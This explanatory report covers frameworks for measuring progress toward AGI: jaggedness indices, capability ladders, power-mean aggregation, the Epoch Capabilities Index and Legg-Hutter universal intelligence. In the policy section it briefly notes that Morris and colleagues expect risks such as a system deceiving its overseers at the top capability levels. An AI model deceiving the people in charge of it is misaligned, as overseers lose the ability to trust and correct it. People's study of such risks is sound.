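The framework's examples use different comparison groups. Morris and colleagues rate Dall-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw, but most people aren't skilled at drawing. They compare AlphaFold with the world's top scientists. The choice of group can change a rating, as it does for GPT-4's bar exam score, which was Competent against all July candidates but not against first-time candidates who passed.

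Google DeepMind's later framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, doesn't require the people in its sample to have the relevant skill, so its comparison is closer to the first row of the table. A system could outperform the median person in that sample in all ten faculties and still fall short of the Competent level in the 2023 framework.

Morris and colleagues also give a quick way to refute a claim of AGI, which is to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. A system could fail a few such tasks and still meet the "most tasks" standard by passing 90% of the list. Morris and colleagues allow for failures too specialised or unusual to matter in practice, but that exception doesn't cover an ordinary task such as telling which way a flag is blowing.

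### The 2026 revision: a floor with spikes above it

In January 2026, two of the original authors and seven colleagues returned to the problem of uneven abilities in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman et al.). They treat a system's AGI level as the floor of its general capability and report the spikes above that floor separately. (This Altman is Dan Altman of Google DeepMind, not OpenAI's Sam Altman.) They present the paper as their own opinion, not company policy.

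Their method first converts each score into a distance from the human average:

z = (model's score − human mean) / human standard deviation

A model's z-score on each task, which measures how far it is above or below people, is capped at a limit such as 3 in either direction so that one vastly superhuman result can't outweigh the others. The set of z-scores is the model's "jaggedness profile", and their standard deviation is its jaggedness index, J. A model with the same z-score on every task has a J of 0, whether it is above or below people.

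They illustrate the method with two of Google's models on the AIME, an American mathematics contest marked out of 15, and on ARC-AGI-1, an early set of visual puzzles from the ARC series.

| | AIME 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 | Average z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human mean (standard deviation) | 6.24 (3.5) | 64.2% (22.8) | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20, z = 1.99 | 41%, z = −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25, z = 2.29 | 75%, z = 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

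With only two tasks, J is half the distance between their z-scores. It fell because the newer model improved much more on the puzzles than on mathematics. Morris and colleagues describe this as the model becoming smoother.

Some of that smoothing comes from the tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already close to full marks on the AIME, so its successor had little room to improve there. A model with perfect scores on both tests would have z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57, giving a J of 0.47 rather than 0, because full marks are further above the human average on one test than on the other. The human comparison groups also differ, since AIME candidates are unusually good at mathematics. A comparison with ordinary adults would make the mathematical spike much higher.

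The index adds a measure of unevenness that the 2023 levels lacked. The system in the worked example has z-scores of 2.33 and −0.52, which give an average of 0.90 and a J of 1.43. A second system at the 82nd percentile on every task would have the same average but a J of 0. Judged by their weakest tasks, the second system is Competent and the first is only Emerging, although the first is far better at half of the tasks. A reader who sees J alongside the level can at least tell that a system with a low level may be very strong at some tasks.

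The floor is vague because the 2026 paper gives a formula for J but not for the floor. If the floor means the worst result, a single weak area determines the level, and the rule is stricter than "most tasks". *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) describes a ladder with this stricter rule. A system reaches a level only if its worst result in every family of tests, such as reasoning, memory and social interaction, passes a threshold.

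A system's floor may also be a poor predictor of its effects. Morris and colleagues expect models with an Emerging floor to affect society less, even if they have great strengths, because most work needs at least some memory and planning. Yet they also suggest that a very jagged system could transform society well before its floor reaches AGI. The mathematical results of 2026 support the second view, at least for science, since the systems that settled famous problems did not need to be good at everyday vision.

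### Other ladders

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, divide generality more finely than "narrow" and "general":

- G.0: no ability in any domain
- G.1: one task, such as a single game
- G.2: a set of closely related tasks, such as board games
- G.3: several domains that need different cognitive abilities
- G.4: the majority of human cognitive domains
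- G.5: all human cognitive tasks

Generality is one of four ratings in their framework. The others are autonomy, efficacy (how far a system can affect its surroundings) and the complexity of the goals it can pursue. They rated four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
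| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Each system ends up with four ratings, which put only some systems in order. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rates at least as high as ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo on all four, and the Waymo car rates higher than AlphaGo on all four. The other three of the six pairs have no overall order. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't need one, because each rating is meant to inform a different safeguard. For example, a highly autonomous system may need constant monitoring, while one that acts in the physical world needs stricter safety checks.

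OpenAI's scale gives each AI system a single rank. In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that the company had shown its staff a scale with five stages: chatbots, "reasoners" that solve problems as well as people, agents that take actions, innovators that help with invention, and organisations, meaning AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. OpenAI placed itself at the first stage, close to the second.

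That ladder assumes AI will pass the stages in order. But in 2026, AI systems produced original mathematics, which is fourth-stage work, while OpenAI's agents, which belong to the third stage, were still unreliable at longer research tasks. The same company's AI could therefore count as stage three or stage four. Comparing AI to a child of a particular age causes the same problem.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, rates AI systems in nine separate domains instead of giving them an overall rank. Its AI Capability Indicators of June 2025 cover domains such as language, problem solving, vision and robotic intelligence. Each domain has five levels, and the top level is roughly equivalent to human ability. The first ratings, which are now old, put the leading systems of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 in every domain, with a 3 for language and a 2 for social interaction. As with ADeLe's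 levels, a 3 in one domain need not mean as much progress as a 3 in another.

### Whether a definition can settle a dispute

Two critiques from 2026 ask whether any of these definitions can support a yes-or-no answer about AGI. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, scored definitions on how well independent judges could use them to decide whether a system qualifies:

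| Definition of AGI | Testable | Requires breadth | Clear about autonomy | Clear standard of comparison | Stable over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | partial | high | high | partial | partial |
| Matching a well-educated adult on CHC abilities | high | high | partial | high | partial |
| Learning new skills efficiently | high | high | partial | high | partial |
| Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial |
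| Beating people at cognitive tasks | partial | low | low | low | low |

Aguilera Briones marks Levels of AGI down for having no set of tests and for leaving the comparison with people incomplete. Aguilera Briones deliberately doesn't total the scores, because a total would hide the disagreements between the definitions. The table still supports some rankings. Levels of AGI scores at least as well as the economic definition on every criterion, but neither it nor the CHC definition dominates the other.

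Aguilera Briones then applied the definitions to the claim that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only the last definition in the table could support the claim. The systems ranked as Emerging under Levels of AGI, and the claim could not be judged under the economic definition without evidence about jobs.

Some of that evidence is out of date. The case against the claim under "learning new skills efficiently" relied on a 2025 competition in which the best entry solved 24% of a set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. GPT-6 Astra has since surpassed people on most levels of the next test in that series. The scores are also one person's judgement, and Aguilera Briones acknowledges that independent raters still need to try the method. But the main point still holds, because new evidence can't settle a dispute between people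 who use different definitions.

Aguilera Briones adds that it matters who controls a definition. Google DeepMind researchers wrote Levels of AGI, and the choice of tests and future revisions remain linked to the company, whose models the framework would rate. Aguilera Briones doesn't treat this as evidence of bias in the 2023 ratings, but it is a good reason for someone outside the company to do the rating if a law or contract depends on the result.

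In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues mathematically that nobody can call a system "general" without specifying a distribution of tasks, meaning which tasks there are and how often each comes up. In the proof, a system that succeeds at one task and fails at another passes any test of breadth if only the first task comes up, and fails if only the second does. Likewise, the system in the worked example would be a Virtuoso on a list of its strong tasks and Emerging on a list of its weak ones.

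A claim about generality can have a clear meaning without specifying a distribution of tasks. One of Majumdar's own theorems shows that a system's lowest average score under any distribution equals its score on its worst task. A system that passed every task would therefore pass under every distribution, although probably no system or person could do that. For a system that fails some tasks, Majumdar is right that the mix of tasks matters.

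Majumdar also states that arbitrarily small changes to the mix can cost a system its AGI status. This is true only of a system close to the limit. Let δ be the share of failures that the definition allows and f the share that the system has now. If a fraction η of the tasks is replaced by one that the system always fails, its new failure rate is (1 − η)f + η. This exceeds δ when

η > (δ − f) / (1 − f).

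If a level allows failure on up to 10% of tasks, a system that fails 9.5% loses its status when slightly more than half a percent of the task mix changes. A system that fails 2% can keep its status through a change of up to about 8%. A label is therefore reasonably robust when the failure rate is well below the limit, and a rating should include that rate as well as the level.

### Rating the models of 2026

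Levels of AGI has no official test, so any rating of a current model is a judgement. Mollick calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, which is close to "almost Competent" on the 2023 scale because his standard is also what most skilled people can do. METR's comparisons with skilled people place the best models at Competent or higher in coding. But leading models still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its staff, and did worse than ordinary people on everyday visual questions.

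The best models of late 2026 are probably Competent AGI if "most tasks" means a bare majority of those done on a computer, but probably still Emerging AGI if it means 90% of all non-physical tasks or if a system's weakest task sets its level.

### The policy case for rough levels

Morris and colleagues compare their framework to the levels of driving automation, which gave regulators and carmakers a common vocabulary for self-driving cars. Levels can also show that people who seem to disagree about when AGI will arrive are talking about different stages, and so could both be right. In 2023, two researchers argued that language models were already AGIs because they could do so many things. Their use of the term corresponds to the Emerging level. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, which is closer to Virtuoso.

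The other argument is that different levels bring different risks. At the lower levels, Morris and colleagues expect most harm to come from people misusing AI or relying on it when it is wrong. An Expert AGI would make fewer mistakes but could displace many workers. They think extreme risks, such as a system deceiving the people in charge of it, are most likely to emerge at the top two levels. A government that plans only for the arrival of AGI could miss the earlier problems.

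The levels are well suited to planning, where a rough answer is often enough. They are much less suited to law, since a company could move its model up or down several levels by choosing the tasks and the comparison group. A system's overall level can also hide a specific danger. Morris and colleagues warn that a system might learn a lot of chemical engineering before it learns to reason well about ethics. A regulator worried about chemical weapons would do better to test a system's chemical engineering ability directly.

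## Weighting breadth against peak performance

Anyone who combines several scores into one has to choose how far strengths can make up for weaknesses, which is called compensability. An ordinary average allows full compensation, since ten extra points in mathematics cancel out ten missing points in memory. A school that requires its pupils to pass every subject allows no compensation, and neither does a level of AGI that depends on a system's worst result.

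### Power means

One formula covers the usual rules. The power mean of n scores is

M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The exponent p sets the compensability, or how far high scores can make up for low ones. The lower p is, the more the low scores count. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it gives the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. Prunty and colleagues used a weighted geometric mean to match AI systems with jobs. When p is −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, which is n divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals. As p approaches negative infinity, the result approaches the lowest score, and as p approaches positive infinity, it approaches the highest.

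Suppose a specialist system scores 100, 100 and 10 on three abilities, while an all-rounder scores 60 on each.

| Rule | p | Specialist | All-rounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | towards +∞ | 100 | 60 |
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 70 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 46 | 60 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 25 | 60 |
| Lowest score | towards −∞ | 10 | 60 |

The specialist scores higher than the generalist on the arithmetic mean (70 to 60) but lower on the geometric mean (46 to 60). The two systems tie when p is about 0.52. None of these rules ranks a system below one that it dominates, so the choice of rule can reverse the order of two systems only when neither dominates the other.

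No single rule is right for all work, because different jobs combine abilities in different ways. To see this, treat the scores as percentage chances of success at three independent steps:

- If a job needs all three steps, the specialist succeeds 10% of the time and the all-rounder 0.6³ ≈ 22%.
- If a job needs one step chosen at random, the specialist succeeds 70% of the time and the all-rounder 60%.
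- If any one of the steps is enough and the system can try all three, the specialist always succeeds and the all-rounder succeeds 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94% of the time.

Choosing an exponent is therefore partly a guess about what kind of work the system will do.

### Fourati's average over the rules

In October 2025, Fares Fourati, a researcher at the Saudi university KAUST, proposed a measure that doesn't depend on a single exponent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* calculates the power mean for every p from −1 to 1 and averages the results:

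score = ½ ∫₋₁¹ M_p dp

Fourati applied this to the ten ability scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-5. He used the first version of those scores, in which GPT-5's total was 58% instead of the published 57%.

| Model | Arithmetic mean | p = 0.5 | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Fourati's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

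GPT-5 scores 34 points lower on Fourati's measure than on the arithmetic mean, a drop slightly larger than its 31-point lead over GPT-4 on the arithmetic mean.

Fourati argues for a stricter rule on the grounds that abilities depend on one another. For example, reasoning requires working memory, and learning requires long-term memory. On this view, a system that completely lacks an essential ability isn't general, no matter how high its average score is.

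As further support, Fourati notes that GPT-5 scored about 10% to 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, depending on the version of the model, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because a model's score on a puzzle test depends on how hard the makers made it, and GPT-5 would have scored closer to 58% on an easier one.

Averaging over exponents still requires someone to choose the range. Fourati's range includes many rules stricter than the arithmetic mean and none that give more credit to peaks than it does.

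### What a zero does to the score

GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other nine scores are, so Fourati replaces each zero with a floor of one millionth. For the published 57% profile, with scores from 0 to 1, the product is then

0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.000001 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3 ≈ 7.3 × 10⁻⁹

The tenth root of this is about 0.15, or 15%. If the scores run from 0 to 100 instead, a floor of one millionth is a hundred times smaller relative to the other scores, and the geometric mean falls to about 10%. (The paper defines its scores on the 0-to-100 scale, but its 16% fits only the 0-to-1 scale.) A floor of 1% would give the same model, with the same abilities, 39%.

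Fourati's measure is steadier because it also includes rules under which a zero lowers the score less. It gives the published profile about 23% with either of the tiny floors, but 36% with a floor of 1%.

The stricter rules also predict very large gains from repairing one weakness. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 instead of 0 on memory storage and is otherwise identical. On the published profile, this change has the following effects:

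| Rule | Storage at 0 | Storage at 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 57% | 60% |
| Geometric mean (floor of one millionth, 0-to-1 scale) | 15% | 54% |
| Fourati's measure (same floor) | 23% | 54% |

The first percentage point of memory raises the geometric mean from 15% to 39%, while the other 29 points raise it only to 54%. It is hard to believe that gaining a barely detectable memory would matter so much more than improving it to a useful one.

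Fourati's measure can also produce a strange ranking. A system with perfect scores on nine abilities and zero on the tenth would get about 38%, so it would rank below a system that scored 40% on everything. If the missing ability were long-term memory, the first system would give excellent advice but need to be told the background again every day. Most people would probably still prefer it to the second.

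A zero in this profile doesn't always mean an ability is absent, since GPT-5 could do some visual reasoning but got no credit for it. In an appendix, Fourati also applies the geometric mean within each of the ten abilities. This lowers GPT-5's hearing score from 60% to about 1%, because the model scored zero on small parts such as rhythm and telling whether nonsense words rhyme.

Fourati concludes that even 24% is optimistic. But almost anyone will score zero on at least one task if the list is long enough. Hendrycks's list, for example, includes generating short videos.

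The position of zero matters even when nobody scores zero. Suppose the testers add some very easy questions to the third test, which give both the specialist and the all-rounder 20 extra marks. Their scores become (100, 100, 30) and (60, 60, 80), and the specialist moves ahead on the geometric mean, by 66.9 to 66.0. (The geometric mean does have an advantage here over the arithmetic mean, which is that halving everyone's marks on one test can't change its ranking.)

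### The case for the weakest ability

Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean for their total score, even though they compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its horsepower, however good the other parts are. Demis Hassabis made a similar argument when he objected to calling systems "PhD-level" when they can still fail at simple counting.

The best evidence for this view comes from ordinary work, where one bad part can make the whole piece unusable. The leading models met 65% of Epoch AI's requirements for its own tasks, but Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or revised every piece if a person had submitted it. The requirements the models met may also have been mostly the easier ones. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run. Claude Fable 5.1 designed a cluttered chart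 despite having many examples of Epoch AI's style.

Until a model meets the full standard, somebody has to check its work and fix the mistakes. Hong and colleagues think this may explain why AI has had less economic effect than its benchmark scores suggest. They expect people to hand over each task when a model can do all of it acceptably, as Epoch AI has partly done with basic charts.

The engine comparison works less well for intelligence as a whole, because an engine uses all its main parts whenever it runs, while few tasks use every mental ability. The weakest-ability rule therefore makes most sense when applied to a single task and only to the abilities that task needs.

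### The case for the peaks

Others have called a system AGI despite its weaknesses. The economist Tyler Cowen did so when OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. The AI newsletter Latent Space reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, "Greg", presumably the company's president Greg Brockman, said AGI had arrived, though he has an obvious interest in saying so.

Ethan Mollick took a middle position. According to OODA Loop's *On Jagged AGI*, he called o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro "Jagged AGI" because they were unreliable even at some mundane tasks but superhuman in many areas.

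The case for giving peak performance more weight is that people can make up for a system's weaknesses. A mathematician can use a correct proof from a system that can't read a clock. If a system is far better than any person at something valuable, its effect on the world may depend much more on that ability than on its average performance.

Mollick tested Claude Fable 5.2 by asking it to start a business that would make at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sales reps about park and water projects before they went out to bid. It then read the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues. Mollick teaches entrepreneurship and would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced this by the end of a semester.

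He stopped the experiment before the business launched, partly because he didn't know how well the model would handle sales and marketing. But he suspected that he could make a real attempt at the business with a few hours of human work a week. A person would then be making up for the model's weakness, but this would take at least 20 times as much human work as he had asked for.

Peak performance alone can't be enough for AGI. If only the highest score counted, a chess program would qualify. Mollick's own standard also requires breadth.

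### Weights that depend on the purpose

A third position is that nobody can weigh breadth against peak performance until they know what the system is for. Someone buying a model has a particular job in mind and can investigate how much each ability matters for that job.

Artificial Analysis has built separate indexes for fields such as law, finance and healthcare. According to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*, each index weights capabilities by how often they appear in that field's real tasks. The weights draw on a classification of work similar to O*NET, the US government's database of what people do in each occupation.

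Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue against choosing test areas based on O*NET or each industry's share of the economy. They want to track the most advanced models, and many tasks already don't justify the price of Fable 5.2. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 areas where they expect such models to matter most, including chip design, biology and quantitative trading. They deliberately left out government and real estate.

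These choices don't conflict, because they serve different purposes. A law firm needs to know how well a model does the firm's legal work, while an investor may care more about whether the newest models can design chips. A ranking made for either purpose doesn't show which model is more intelligent in general.

This third position seems the most defensible because it explains when each of the others is right. The weakest ability matters most when a job needs every step and nobody will check the result, while peak performance matters most when a person can choose which parts to hand over. The purpose should determine not only how much weight each ability gets, but also whether strength in one can make up for weakness in another. A hospital might reject any model that often invents facts, since charm can't make up for dangerous advice, and then rank the rest by a weighted average.

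### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) bases the importance of each benchmark on the results, not on a particular job. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which describes the underlying method, combined about 40 benchmarks to estimate the capabilities of about 200 models. Most models had scores for only some of the benchmarks, and the benchmarks differ greatly in difficulty, so a simple average would not have worked.

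The index uses item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who have taken different exams. If several models have taken both test A and test B, their results show how much harder B is. Researchers can then compare a model that took only A with one that took only B.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark as

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

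Here C is the model's capability, which is its ECI score, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the expected score changes on either side of that point. Two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4 show the effect:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
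| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing values that make the expected scores fit the actual ones. It includes a model only if at least four of its results are between 10% and 90%. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

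In the ECI, a high score on one test can do a lot to offset a low score on another. Suppose a model scores 72% on ARC-AGI, which fits an ECI of 150, but 39% on WeirdML, which fits 140. The index gives it the single number that best fits both results.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also has a version of Fourati's floor problem, mostly at the top of the scale. Its formula cannot produce a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI treats a perfect score as 99.9%. On ARC-AGI's curve alone, 99.9% corresponds to an ECI of about 178 and 99% to about 167. A model's results on other benchmarks reduce the effect, but Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, concludes that the choice of cap still matters.

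### What the index can rank

Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Hong reported later that month that GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with it. The previous record was 169, held by GPT-6 Astra, which had scored 166 when it came out. Epoch AI has since changed its statistical method, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average, and scores can also shift as new results come in.

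A score of 174 means nothing by itself, and saying that one model's score is 10% higher than another's makes no sense, just as it wouldn't for temperatures in degrees Celsius. Differences between scores are more informative. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so Fable 5.2's five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra equals about four months of progress.

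Epoch AI's *FAQ* adds that when the index launched, a five-point gain roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double every 4.3 months. METR's figures from March 2025 to November 2026 imply a doubling about every 4.2 months, so the two scales show a similar pace of progress.

There is good reason to rank AI models on a single scale, because a model that does well in one subject usually does well in others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones.

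Bogaart and colleagues also use the new method to estimate the chance that one model is more capable than another. They report a 72% chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. Yet Fable 5.1 beat Astra when Lee looked only at software engineering. The 99% is the chance that Astra is higher on this one scale, assuming that one scale is adequate, rather than the chance that Astra is the better choice for a programmer. Epoch AI acknowledges that a single number oversimplifies capability, and that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it excels in its field.

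### Placing people on the index

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index has no human baseline and no score that corresponds to AGI.

The ECI formula can give a person a score, but the score may be meaningless. Suppose a visual puzzle test has a difficulty of 150 and a science test has a difficulty of 140, because AI models do worse on the puzzles. Both have a slope of 0.2. An ordinary person gets 90% on the puzzles, which fits an ECI of 161, and 25% on the science questions, which fits 135. A compromise score of 148 would imply 40% on the puzzles and 83% on the science, even though the person does much better on the puzzles.

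The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab ran into this problem when it added groups of people to the closely related scale from the *Rosetta Stone* work. With all 38 benchmarks included, the scale ranked average people above experts in their own fields. Most of the average people's results were on common-sense tests, which people find easy but AI models had found hard, so the method counted those results as evidence of high capability. Skilled people from outside the relevant field had mostly taken difficult science tests, and they scored only 22% on GPQA Diamond.

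The group then removed eight benchmarks that people find easy. This put the human groups in the expected order:

| Group or model | Estimated capability |
|---|---|
| Average person | 0.55 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 |
| Expert in the field | 2.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.54 |
| GPT-5 | 2.81 |
| Committee of experts | 2.97 |
| Top performer | 4.53 |

These numbers use the scale's original units, not ECI points. They are very rough because most of the human groups had results on only two to four benchmarks. One of the discarded human baselines came from three volunteers.

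A reader objected that models can't have passed the experts, since experts still have jobs. The group replied that the comparison covers only accuracy on closed-ended technical questions, not professional work. The ranking is reasonable within that limit. But the eight discarded benchmarks were the ones on which ordinary people did best compared with machines, so the table can't show whether any of these models was more capable than a person overall.

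## Universal intelligence, a mathematical single scale

When the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab removed eight benchmarks, people moved up and down its scale. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to avoid choosing tests by including every test a computer could run.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter surveyed about 70 informal definitions of intelligence, summarised them as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned this summary into a formula. Unlike an IQ score, an agent's score on this formula doesn't depend on how others perform.

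### The formula

The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ.

The terms are:

- *π, the agent*: anything that chooses actions in response to what has happened so far. It could be a program or a person pressing buttons.
- *μ, an environment*: anything that answers each action with an observation and a reward. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and wins a dollar if it is right. A good agent learns to guess one, and changes its guess if the coins turn out to be biased.
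- *V(π, μ)*: the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter include only computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so V is between 0 and 1.
- *K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity*: the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself.
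- *2^(−K(μ))*: the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit of program.

The formula is a weighted sum, so it allows the same full compensation as an ordinary average.

### Why simple environments count most

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter base the weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An intelligence test might ask for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. Test makers mark 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler. If simple environments carry the most weight, an agent that prefers simple explanations will do well on average.

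A complex environment can be easy, for example if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty because the agent has to work out what kind of environment it is in.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the effort to relate intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection has some force because, even if a learner should expect simple explanations to be true, it doesn't follow that success in a simple world should count for more than success in a complicated one.

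The weights also shrink quickly as complexity increases. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), an agent's score depends almost entirely on its performance in environments with a complexity of 100 or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that.

### A ranking that reverses

Suppose there are only two environments. On reference machine 1, the shortest program for the first environment is 1 bit long and the shortest for the second is 3 bits. On reference machine 2, these lengths are swapped. Agent A gets the full reward in the first environment and nothing in the second, while agent B does the opposite.

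| | Weight of first environment | Weight of second environment | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 2⁻¹ = 0.5 | 2⁻³ = 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Machine 2 | 2⁻³ = 0.125 | 2⁻¹ = 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

Agent A scores four times as high as agent B on machine 1 but a quarter as high on machine 2, although neither agent has changed.

Programming languages differ in much the same way. A task about sorting lists takes a short program in a language with built-in tools for lists and a longer one in a language without them.

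The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of machine can change an environment's weight. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other by running a translation program. If that program is c bits long, switching machines can add at most c bits to any environment's complexity. If translation takes at most c bits in each direction, no weight can rise or fall by a factor of more than 2^c.

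This guarantees the order of two agents only when their scores are very far apart. One agent's score could fall by a factor of 2^c while the other's rose by the same factor, so the order is guaranteed only if one score is more than 2^(2c) times the other. In the toy case c is 2, and A would have needed to score more than 16 times as high as B. If c is 10, the ratio must exceed a million. A real translation program is much longer than ten bits, which is little more than a single character of text.

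### How far a score can move

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how bad this can get. They used AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which by definition has the highest possible score on the machine it was designed for. (It could never run on a real computer.)

The proof uses an environment in which the first action AIXI would take leads to a reward of 0 forever, and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. It then uses a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. AIXI scores at most 0.001 on that machine, while an agent that starts with any other action scores at least 0.999. Every other environment keeps a thousandth of its old weight, as if its program were only about ten bits longer.

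Conversely, for any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, there is a machine on which it scores almost as high as any agent can.

Nobody would choose such a machine to test an AI system, and Leike and Hutter call their own examples unnatural. But nobody has found a satisfactory rule for which machines are natural. One attempt was to look for machines that others could easily imitate, but the calculation had no solution. Another idea is to allow only machines with a short translation to some standard machine, but somebody has to choose the standard machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that a Legg-Hutter score is subjective, although AIXI may still serve as a gold standard for AI.

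The idea remains useful as theory. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Legg and Hutter, describes a continuum of machine intelligence from human-level AGI through superintelligence to "Universal AI" at the theoretical limit.

### Turning the formula into a test

Even if everyone agreed on a machine, nobody could calculate the score exactly, because no general method can compute K. To show that a 50-bit program is the shortest, someone would have to rule out every shorter one. However long they waited, some of those programs would still be running, and no method can always tell whether a program will eventually stop. Finding a shorter program lowers the estimate of K, but an even shorter one might exist.

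In 2010, José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed getting round this by testing an agent on a random sample of environments. They wanted the test to suit any system, including a robot or an extraterrestrial.

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) built a working version. They generated random programs in BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, and used each program as an environment. Long programs are less likely to come up by chance, so the sampling gives simple environments more weight without calculating K. They discarded programs that took more than 1,000 steps to respond to an action. They also ran each program again with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

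"An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure" reports tests of several learning programs. The simplest kept an average of the reward that followed each action. The most advanced, MC-AIXI, was a rough approximation of AIXI. When each agent had 100,000 turns per environment, the scores were in the expected order, with MC-AIXI first. With fewer turns, MC-AIXI did worse relative to the others because it learned slowly, so the ranking also depended on how long the test lasted.

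Small changes to the BF machine made little difference, which is mildly reassuring. But all the variants were versions of one language, and Legg and Veness acknowledge that they need to try other machines.

No people took that test, but Insa-Cabrera and colleagues compared people with a machine in 2011, using tiny environments with three, six or nine states. According to Legg and Veness, people did no better than a simple learning program that stores its estimates in a table. They suspect that the environments' random patterns suited algorithms better than people. They may be right, but a scale defined without reference to humans will include many environments that people find strange. Legg and Hutter themselves wondered whether a person's universal intelligence might be "not that high" compared with that of some learning algorithms.

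### Language models as the reference machine

Hernández-Orallo had also worked on the earlier C-test (1998), which uses letter sequences. In the sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x, for example, the next letter is g, because a series that goes backwards (a, z, y, x) alternates with one that skips every second letter (a, c, e, g). The test replaces K with Kt, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Kt can be calculated because a program that has run for long enough can no longer have the lowest total.

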